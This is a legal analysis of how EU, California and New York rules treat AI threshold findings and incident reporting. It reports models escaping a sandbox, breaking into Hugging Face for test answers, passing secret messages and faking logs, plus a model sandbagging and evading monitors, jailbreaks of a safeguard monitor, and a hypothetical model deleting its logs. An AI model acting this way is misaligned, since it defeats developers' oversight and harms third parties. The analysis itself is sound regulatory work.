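A risk can reach a tier and still be acceptable. The company explains in its framework how it uses its tiers, and will typically treat a model at a given tier as acceptable if certain safeguards are in place. It must judge each risk separately and then the overall risk, and must justify in its framework why its criteria lead to an acceptable result.

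The company must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that testers did not draw out the model's full ability. Suppose the biology tier starts at an uplift of 10 percentage points and a study measures 8, but the testers think better prompting could have added another 3. A company applying the margin would treat the model as having reached the tier. The margin must also allow for later improvements in the model and for attackers getting around safeguards.

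The Code therefore deals with doubtful cases more fully than the state laws do. A signatory that cannot rule out that a model has reached a tier must take that doubt into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It can probably also classify the model as a precaution, by assuming that the model has reached the tier and showing that its safeguards would be good enough. It would still have to run the tests, because it must complete the full assessment before release however it classifies the model.

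Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using the model if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or if it can reasonably foresee that they soon will not be, it has to bring them down to an acceptable level first. It must do three things:

1. Keep the model off the market, restrict its release, or withdraw or recall it, as necessary.
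2. Add safeguards.
3. Repeat the assessment from the beginning, including the acceptance determination.

The commitment covers development and use as well as release. A company that judged a model too dangerous even for its own researchers could not keep using it internally while it worked on a fix. But a company can judge the risk differently for different activities. It might decide that the risk is acceptable while 40 vetted engineers use the model on a secure network, but unacceptable if anyone who pays can use it.

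The signatory makes these decisions itself, although the Code gives some guidance on who should be involved. Under Measure 8.1, a signatory can satisfy the Code's rules on internal responsibility partly by giving the job of supporting and monitoring risk management to a senior executive who does not also run research or product development. It can use a different arrangement if it still defines the responsibilities clearly.

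### Safeguards and security

The Code leaves the choice of safeguards to the company. Measure 5.1 requires them to be appropriate and to withstand attempts to defeat them, for example by jailbreaking or retraining the model. Suitable safeguards include removing dangerous material from the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse certain requests, and opening access in stages, starting with vetted users. Which safeguards work also depends on how the company releases the model, since a filter on the company's own servers does not affect anyone running downloaded weights.

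The duty to protect the weights applies throughout the model's life, including before release. Measure 6.1 requires the company to state which attackers it intends to keep out, taking into account its models' current and expected capabilities. The list must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. The glossary defines such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. Measure 6.2 points to a list of protections, such as encryption, limits on who can access the weights, and isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out.

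The company may increase these protections in stages as the model becomes more capable, so it may have to move to the next stage after a threshold finding. It can stop protecting the weights once it has published or securely deleted them. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

### The Model Report

A signatory justifies its acceptance determination to the AI Office in a *Model Report*. Under Measure 7.2, the signatory must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable, what safety margins it used, and what conditions could invalidate the explanation. It must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

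Measure 7.3 covers the evidence. The company has to provide:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with an account of how it ran and scored the tests and how it elicited the model's abilities;
- a comparison between the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when testers have fully drawn out the model's abilities;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks for them;
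- descriptions of its safeguards and their limitations.

The AI Office can use the random samples as a modest check on the company's account. If a company reported that its model failed a laboratory-planning test, and three of the five samples showed the model refusing to answer, an official would have reason to suspect that the test measured refusals rather than ability. Five samples out of thousands are weak evidence, which is presumably why the AI Office can request more.

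The company must give the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market. It may remove information only if national security laws require this. Measure 7.7 allows the company to submit the report up to 15 business days late, but only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the reasons for proceeding and describe any major changes in the wider risk landscape. The test results can come later, so the public may have been using the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees them.

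The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release, and no measure requires the company to wait for a reply. The report is not meant for the public. Measure 10.2 requires the company to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and the company may remove sensitive commercial information from that summary.

A company must also keep detailed descriptions of its evaluations and their results for at least ten years after the model's release, and give them to the AI Office on request. This goes well beyond the states' five-year rule for redacted information.

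### When new evidence undermines the report

Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. The grounds could include a change in the model's abilities, a serious incident or near miss, or a better testing method that suggests the original assessment was wrong.

If a better testing method takes an unchanged model over a threshold, the Code requires the company to carry out a new full assessment, decide again whether the risk is acceptable, and update its report. If the company no longer finds the risk acceptable, it must add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. The state laws do not expressly require a new transparency report in this situation.

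The company has "a reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the new evidence to finish a new assessment and update its report. It must then give the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it. But if the update follows a deliberate change to the model, the company must finish the assessment and the update before it releases the change.

Even without new evidence, a company must update the report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. It can skip this if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it on the market in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

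### Outside evaluators

The appendix on evaluations normally requires qualified independent evaluators to test the model in addition to the company's own tests. The company must give them adequate access, information and time. The glossary defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. It sets no threshold at which paid work for one developer makes an evaluator financially dependent, which could cause difficulty in a small field.

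A company can go without an outside evaluator in two cases. The first is the similarly safe exception, which applies here too. The second is when the company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite starting its search early and promptly contacting those it identified. A public call open for 20 business days is one example of a sufficient search. A company that relies on this exception must treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must explain in the Model Report why no outside evaluator took part.

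After a model's release, Measure 3.5 requires the company to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, unless the exception for similarly safe models applies. Evaluators who follow the company's disclosure procedure may publish what they find, and the company normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. The company may therefore have to update its report because of evidence from independent evaluators.

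The AI Office has started asking about these commitments. Its first formal requests for information covered independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

### How much the developer still decides

The company defines the tiers, picks the safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that this leaves the AI Office enforcing definitions that it has little power over and cannot easily compare between companies. She writes that providers decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough without having to disclose these as decisions, and she proposes a public classification that would make them visible.

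Martino Lena is right about who sets the definitions, but her criticism about disclosure is slightly overstated for signatories. Measure 10.1 requires them to track the "key decisions" in their risk assessments and be able to show them to the AI Office on request, and the Model Report must explain the decision to proceed. The public has no right to request these records, and companies whose tiers measure different things are still hard to compare.

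The Code limits a company's choice of tiers by requiring that they be "appropriate", which the glossary ties to best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. If four competitors treat an uplift of 10 points as serious, a company that set its tier at 40 would need a good explanation. But the glossary defines best practice as what the providers of these models accept as working best, so if every company were lenient, best practice would be lenient too.

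Some frameworks contain a *marginal-risk clause*, which covers what a company may do if a competitor deploys a potentially unsafe system. The rationale is that one more dangerous model adds little harm when a similar one is already available. If taken far enough, this reasoning could let every company relax its standards by pointing to another. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office discussed these clauses with signatories on 17 July 2026 and said that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, an article in the German magazine Digital Magazin, adds that the AI Office attached strict requirements on evidence and procedure. A signatory can probably still use such a clause, but it would have to justify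 doing so.

A company could also change its tiers after a finding. Measure 1.3 allows it to update its framework and does not forbid making a tier more lenient. But it would have to explain the change in writing, and the AI Office would receive the explanation with the unredacted framework. The Commission could then request corrective measures, a power it has had under the AI Act since August 2026.

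### Comparison with California and New York

The Code and the state laws differ most over whether a developer has to test at all. In California and New York, a company has to run only the tests it promises to run. Article 55 requires evaluation directly, and signatories to the Code also accept minimum standards for elicitation, staff, time and outside involvement. These standards use words like "adequate" and "appropriate", but a company would clearly fall short of them if it ran a single benchmark and the model refused half the questions.

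The AI Office also receives the scores, methods and samples from a developer's assessments, along with the argument for going ahead, while the states receive only summaries. The public may be better informed under the state laws, which require a transparency report for every new frontier model a developer releases, because the Code requires publication only under certain conditions.

Under state law, a finding bars release only if the developer's own framework provides for that. Under the Code, every signatory has promised not to release a model whose risks it judges unacceptable. A signatory cannot opt out of that promise, but it still writes the criteria for unacceptable risk.

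The state laws are firmer than the Code in one respect. A large developer that breaks its published framework violates SB 53. The Code is voluntary, so the AI Office has to enforce the more general duty in Article 55 instead. If a company publishes one framework for both SB 53 and the Code and includes its European acceptance criteria, California law also requires it to comply with those criteria.

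### The invented case, March to June 2027

Suppose the San Francisco company's framework has a single biology tier, set at an uplift of 10 percentage points, and is otherwise in order. The company's study has measured an uplift of 15 points. The dates below are calculated in weekdays, without adjusting for public holidays.

| Date in 2027 | What the company must do | What the AI Office receives |
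|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Decide whether development and internal use can continue, and begin adding safeguards | Nothing |
| 18 May | Have approved a framework with a higher biology tier | Nothing yet |
| 25 May | Give access to the new framework, if it approved it on 18 May | The new tier and the reason for it |
| 1 June | Have determined that the risks are acceptable | The Model Report, or an interim one |
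| 22 June | Complete the report, if it delayed it | The full Model Report |

On 1 March the company must immediately consider its own use of the model, but it does not have to tell the AI Office anything. Its programmers in California and New York have been using the model, and under Measure 4.2 they may continue only if the company finds the risk from this use acceptable. It might do so because few employees could misuse the model without colleagues noticing, and because it is already limiting access and tightening security as its framework promises. However, the company concludes that releasing the model without further safeguards would pose an unacceptable biological risk.

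The company spends March and April building a filter for biology questions and training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Its framework also needs a new, higher tier. The Code doesn't set a number of days for adding one after a finding, but the framework probably has to be complete by 18 May, two weeks before release. If the company waits until then, the AI Office can read the reason for the change by 25 May. That is a week before the public learns of the finding, and possibly before either state does, since the company might have left the finding out of its April summaries.

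If the outside evaluators start on 3 May and take 20 business days, they finish on Friday 28 May. The company then has one weekday left to read their results, make its acceptance determination and finish the Model Report before releasing the model on Tuesday 1 June. If the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith, the company could send an interim report that day and the rest by 22 June, but it can't postpone the acceptance determination in the same way.

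If the evaluators break the filter on their second day, the company may be unable to release the model in June as planned. It could offer the model only to vetted laboratories, provided it found the risk of this acceptable, or it could improve the filter and repeat the assessment. It could not release the model to everyone in the EU and just describe the problem in its report.

The Code's reporting deadline depends on the EU release date. If the company launched the model in the United States on 1 June and in the EU in September, it would not have to submit a Model Report to the AI Office until September. If it never placed the model on the EU market, it would not have to submit one at all.

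## When does a finding count as an incident that must be reported at once?

A threshold finding alone starts no reporting deadline in California or New York, because both states reserve their short deadlines for *critical safety incidents*. The California Legislature defined four kinds, and New York copied them:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
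- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

An incident is reportable if stolen weights or a loss of control injures even one person. Harm from a catastrophic risk probably has to be far greater, since that term covers only mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage. Theft of the weights alone is not reportable. San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* lists a requirement to report code theft among the provisions that legislators removed before the bill became law.

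SB 53 says in its opening findings that incident reports help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. A threshold finding is direct evidence that such a capability has emerged, but the law's definition of an incident does not include such findings.

### Deception without harm

Deception can be reportable even if it causes no injury or damage. It is also the kind of incident a developer is most likely to discover through its own monitoring, so it matters which cases of deception count.

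Suppose testers give a model a fake opportunity to switch off its monitoring, and it does so and lies about it. The result is not reportable, because the test was designed to elicit that behaviour. Without this exception, developers that tested hardest for deception would have the most to report. The exception does not apply if the same model deletes entries from its own logs while staff are using it to write software.

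The exception is harder to apply when a model falsifies its logs during a test of its hacking ability. It covers only a test designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. A hacking test has a different purpose, so the deception could still be reportable.

The developer must also judge whether the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Neither statute explains what the increase is measured against or how large it must be. A model that hides a failed software check from a programmer has deceived its developer, but this has little to do with mass harm. The case for reporting is much stronger if a model disables the monitoring meant to stop it attacking other networks.

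### Fifteen days or 72 hours

Section 1422 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a shorter reporting deadline than California does and starts it differently. This section includes the European deadlines for comparison.

| Regime | What starts the clock | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Discovering a critical safety incident | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
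| New York | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 72 hours | DIGIT |
| Both states | Discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| EU Code | Becoming aware of the model's involvement in a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

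SB 53 doesn't define "discovering", so a company could argue that it discovers an incident only when it has finished investigating and concluded that every part of the definition of an incident applies. A court might reject that argument.

New York's "reasonable belief" test leaves less room for delay because it depends on the facts the company has, whether or not anyone has concluded that they amount to an incident. In the invented case, suppose an engineer notices gaps in the model's logs on 5 April 2027. On 8 April the security team confirms that the model deleted the entries to hide that it had given itself access to other machines, from which it could have launched attacks. A review committee meets on 28 April and decides that this was a critical safety incident.

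In California, the company must report by 13 May if discovery means the committee's decision, or by 23 April if it means the security team's confirmation. In New York, the facts confirmed on 8 April may already support a reasonable belief, which would make the report due on Sunday 11 April. The company could not extend that deadline by scheduling the committee meeting later.

New York's statute joins its two starting points with "or" and doesn't say which applies if they fall on different dates. Presumably the earlier one applies, since the reasonable-belief test would achieve little if a company could always wait for its own determination. The company could still argue that the facts of 8 April established deception but not a materially increased catastrophic risk. The test also depends on facts the company has learned, so the reporting period might never begin for a company that never examined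 the gaps in the logs.

The 24-hour rule applies only if there is already a critical safety incident, so a developer that merely believes its model could soon help someone commit a murder has no duty to report under this rule. When the rule applies, the developer must tell whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, which may not be the office that receives ordinary incident reports.

All frontier developers must report incidents, even those exempt from publishing a framework because their revenue is too low. California's reporting form has to cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether internal use was involved. New York requires the same. In both states a developer may amend its report later, so it has little reason to wait for a complete account. A large developer that promises in its framework to report a wider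 range of events must do so.

### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to report *serious incidents* without undue delay. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
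- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is broader than the state definitions. A model that permanently shut down a regional power grid could cause a serious incident even if nobody was injured and the damage was well under $1 billion.

Measure 9.3 of the Code of Practice gives signatories a deadline for each type of harm. They must send an initial report within:

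- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or a model copying out its own weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

The reporting deadline runs from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion of a causal link between the model and the harm is enough to require a report. The signatory must update its report at least every four weeks while the case is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

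The Code's five-day category covers cybersecurity breaches, which the AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention. A signatory could therefore argue that a breach is reportable only if it also leads to one of the harms in the Act. But the Code expressly sets a deadline for reporting cyberattacks, so a signatory that did not report a serious one would be taking a risk.

A threshold finding is not a serious incident either, because a test result has not harmed anyone. The deleted logs in the invented case would probably not qualify unless the model had used its access to cause a serious breach. The states' deception category is broader than the European rules in this respect.

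### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a widely used repository of open-source AI tools, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an intruder had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions on its systems within hours. OpenAI said on 21 July that its own models were responsible, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment connected to the outside only through a service for fetching software libraries. They exploited an unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might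 hold the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released.

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local in a statement that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow and the office did not explain in these remarks which part of the definition the hack failed to meet.

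Three of the four kinds of incident are easy to rule out, because nobody reported a death or injury, or losses anywhere near $1 billion. Deception is harder to rule out. The law makes an exception for tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, so KQED goes too far in reporting that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation.

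There was also evidence of deception. In late August the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation, for which OpenAI had given them limited access. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents had found a message board where agents left one another secret messages, some 700 had joined the attack, and agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks like an attempt to subvert OpenAI's monitoring. The office would still have to decide whether it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. It could reasonably say no, since the agents were after test answers and did limited damage. But hundreds of agents had attacked another company without human direction, and with a more destructive goal they could have done much more harm.

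Snow spoke before that investigation came out, so he may not have known about the faked logs. The office's later statement does not indicate that its position had changed.

The timing of any report would also have been open to dispute. OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, but the investigators had agreed to examine only 26 June to 13 July. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, called it "an open question" what the company knew and when, and the deadline under New York's rule would depend on the answer. Even if OpenAI first had enough facts on 21 July, a report would have been due by 24 July in New York, compared with 5 August in California. These dates assume that the hack counted as a critical safety incident, and New York's law was not yet in force.

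The hack looks more clearly reportable under the EU Code, which OpenAI has signed. If it was a serious cybersecurity breach, an initial report was due by 26 July at the latest. OpenAI might have objected that the Act's definition did not cover the harm, or that the breach had too little connection with the EU. KQED reports that a company spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, without naming them.

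State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it strong, though unfinished. By September he was more critical of the veto of his earlier bill, SB 1047. He told Mission Local that it would have covered the hack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". SB 1047's audits might have exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's controls, as Calvin also argues, but that doesn't show they would have prevented the attack. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats changed.

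The final version of SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if it also meets one of the four definitions. While the bill was pending, Wiener's press release on the California State Senate website suggested wider coverage, giving "major cyber-attacks" and loss of control of a model as examples of reportable incidents.

### Proposals to widen the rules

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. In 2025, CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* listed OpenAI among the bill's opponents, although Diario TI notes that the company's letter to Newsom that August did not name the bill.

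OpenAI's proposed definition covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. It would cover the Hugging Face attack and does not require death or injury. But it would not cover a model that escaped its sandbox and deceived its developer without harming an outside company. As Constantin describes it, the proposal also concerns monitoring and sets no deadline for telling the state what the monitoring finds.

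The legislature had only ten days to respond to the request before its session ended on 31 August, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Newsom signed two AI safety bills on 9 September, but these set rules for independent auditors, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* explains, and did not change the incident definitions.

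Nine days later, California Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited AI agents that had worked to defeat companies' security protocols. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he asked state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, and their advice could form the basis of a special legislative session. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that the Hugging Face attack was the example given.

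California published its recommendations on 18 November. According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), they include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing during training and deployment, and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The article mentions no bill to enact the incident reporting changes. Eight days earlier, in a report on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues also said that California would need to ensure that the government received enough information about serious incidents.

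If California's definition included loss-of-control incidents, it would cover many escapes and break-ins that harm nobody. It would still not cover the hypothetical company's biology finding of 1 March, because the company had full control of its model during the study.

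## What have developers done on reaching their thresholds since the duties began?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published threshold findings since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. OpenAI twice announced that a model had reached, or might have reached, a new level of hacking ability, and released the model with extra safeguards each time. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached one of its two weapons thresholds. A watchdog group has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by not following its own framework, which OpenAI denies. California has since sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

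### GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It tested the model under its Preparedness Framework, which began as a voluntary policy and sets High and Critical levels for several dangerous abilities. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyberattacks, for example by running whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets by itself.

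OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model's launch as the first that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI called this approach precautionary, since it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached that level. But it also said that it could not rule the level out, which makes this a threshold finding as well.

OpenAI relied on three tests, each with a score that would indicate possible High ability. In the first, the model had to break into practice software and retrieve a hidden code. The second used known flaws in real web applications, and in the third, the model had to attack simulated computer networks from start to finish. Earlier models had missed the required score on at least one test, while GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three.

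Most of the change came from the simulated networks, where GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of the 15 scenarios and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, completed 8. The two models scored the same on the first test, and 90 and 87 per cent on the second. A scenario counted as complete if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts, which is a sensible measure of its best performance.

OpenAI said that passing did not prove the model was High, partly because the simulated networks had no active defenders to interrupt an attack and contained fewer distractions than a real network. As evidence against a High rating, it also reported that the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios set by Irregular, an outside security company.

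Alongside the classification, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added a two-stage monitor to catch dangerous exchanges, and required heavy users of the riskier functions to verify their identity. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also held back full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers automate the model at scale.

According to the system card, testers spent 3,526 hours attacking the monitor and found six universal jailbreaks, methods that defeated it on every request in a sample set. The UK's AI Security Institute developed one of its own in about ten hours. OpenAI decided not to delay the release over these findings, because a user who got past one safeguard would still face others. It based that decision on a longer internal report, which the system card only summarizes.

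### The first complaint

Within days the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the complaint concerned safeguards against the model itself, such as measures to stop it from deceiving OpenAI or sabotaging safety research. The group said that the Preparedness Framework required these safeguards once a model reached the High capability level in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

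OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the system card, it had already called the wording "ambiguous" and conceded that it could seem to require such safeguards for every High model used inside the company. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for High models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. In its view, GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability.

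OpenAI probably did not meet the stricter version of the requirement. It monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it wrote that this monitoring did not prevent harm in the way that a full report on internal safeguards would need to show. If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, OpenAI's own description of its monitoring supports the complaint.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI wrote on X that the wording of OpenAI's framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. That seems fair, since a company that can wait until release day to interpret its framework can choose whichever reading suits it.

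OpenAI's position has a weakness even on its own reading. The company applied the safeguards when it could not rule out dangerous hacking ability, but when it could not measure autonomy properly, it assumed that the model lacked it. It had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and its experts' judgement. Yet elsewhere in the system card it wrote that the network scenarios suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on hard problems after tens of hours. This does not prove that the model had the autonomy OpenAI had in mind.

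California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little of companies beyond following a plan they wrote themselves.

### Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic, which rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1, for help with making known kinds of weapon, and CB-2, for help with making novel ones. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, Anthropic treats CB-1 as reached but not CB-2.

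The conclusion that the model was below CB-2 is the more important of the two, because CB-2 is the higher threshold and outsiders would find the conclusion hard to check. Such a judgement can be close, as it was for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for vetted partners in June, and launched Claude Fable 5, a related model with added cybersecurity and biological safeguards, for broader use. Anthropic wrote in the system card for the two models that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2.

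Both statements can be true, because a model could save a skilled team months of work on a known pathogen and still be of little use in designing a new one. But the conclusion depends on where Anthropic set its threshold, and another company with the same results might have reported crossing its own. By publishing the finding about uplift, Anthropic at least gave critics a specific claim to dispute.

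Faegre Drinker also reports that Anthropic suspended access to powerful cybersecurity models soon after the June launch, and that the company said the US government had cited national security. Federal concerns therefore seem to have affected access to these models more directly than SB 53 did, since it gives California no power to restrict a release.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. By the time it released Astra on 3 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model did reach Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the first of its models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected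 systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI disclosed the finding about four weeks earlier than SB 53 required, since its transparency report was not due until release. But it had other reasons to disclose, because staying silent about its next model's hacking ability would have been awkward after the Hugging Face attack in July.

OpenAI added safeguards for use inside the company as well as by customers. It isolated Astra more strictly, encrypted saved copies of the model, and monitored everything it did, including its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Astra also had to pass an evaluation of its behaviour before staff could use it. In February, OpenAI had been reviewing internal use only after it had happened. For customers, it extended monitoring for misbehaviour to all use of the model with tools, at what it called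 a "significant compute cost".

The company also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

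OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. The results still matter for every later finding, because if a model can hide an ability from its testers, the developer may sincerely report that the model is below a threshold it has crossed.

### The second complaint: missing risk tiers

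On 28 May, between these two releases, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and that the new document applied relevant parts of it to specific legal duties. The new framework covers four kinds of risk and sorts models into tiers by capability.

| Risk in the Frontier Governance Framework | Tiers | Nearest category in the Preparedness Framework |
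|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Cybersecurity; Tier 2 closely matches High and Tier 3 resembles Critical |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three | Biological and chemical |
| Harmful manipulation | None defined | None |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly described as exploratory | AI self-improvement, which covers only part of the risk |

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times by not following this framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the company had not assigned a tier in any category to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. For GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, OpenAI had published assessments under the Preparedness Framework instead. The Midas Project objected most strongly to the lack of a loss-of-control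 assessment, which it said the Preparedness Framework did not provide.

OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It said it shared its findings through its system cards and frameworks. It also said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and that the newer document explained how its practices aligned with regulatory requirements. These statements do not show whether OpenAI had assigned tiers privately.

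### Why it matters which framework is binding

In February the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the one that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow, and the reply that Nolan reported disputed the group's reading of the framework but not the framework's legal status. Since May it has been clearer which framework the California law applies to, because OpenAI states in the Frontier Governance Framework that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under that law.

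This choice affects what California can enforce. Suppose the Preparedness Framework promises a safeguard for a model at Critical, the Frontier Governance Framework doesn't mention it, and OpenAI releases the model without it. OpenAI could argue that it had broken only a voluntary promise. The state could reply that OpenAI says the two documents set out its practices "together", and that the Frontier Governance Framework, which is binding, refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for more detail on how OpenAI governs deployment. A court might accept that for the parts the binding document refers to, but probably not for every promise in the Preparedness Framework.

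The binding document is also narrower in some ways. It covers models OpenAI has released outside the company, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. The February complaint was about safeguards for internal use, so anyone making a similar complaint today would first have to show that the new framework covered the model.

The new framework creates duties that the Preparedness Framework does not. According to the new framework, OpenAI currently estimates the probability and severity of harm from three of the four risks, including loss of control. Before releasing a model, it runs tests that indicate whether the model has reached a new tier, and it reviews the tiers for each risk when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI won't release the model unless it adds safeguards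 that reduce the risk to an acceptable level. California can enforce all these promises, even if OpenAI calls a different document the foundation of its approach.

It is less certain whether OpenAI promised to assign tiers to every model. Forlini reports that the company committed to giving each new model a tier in each of the four categories, and to different safeguards for each tier. In the text, OpenAI commits to less on both points. It says it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", it defines no tiers for manipulation, and it does not list safeguards tier by tier. The complaint therefore looks weak on manipulation.

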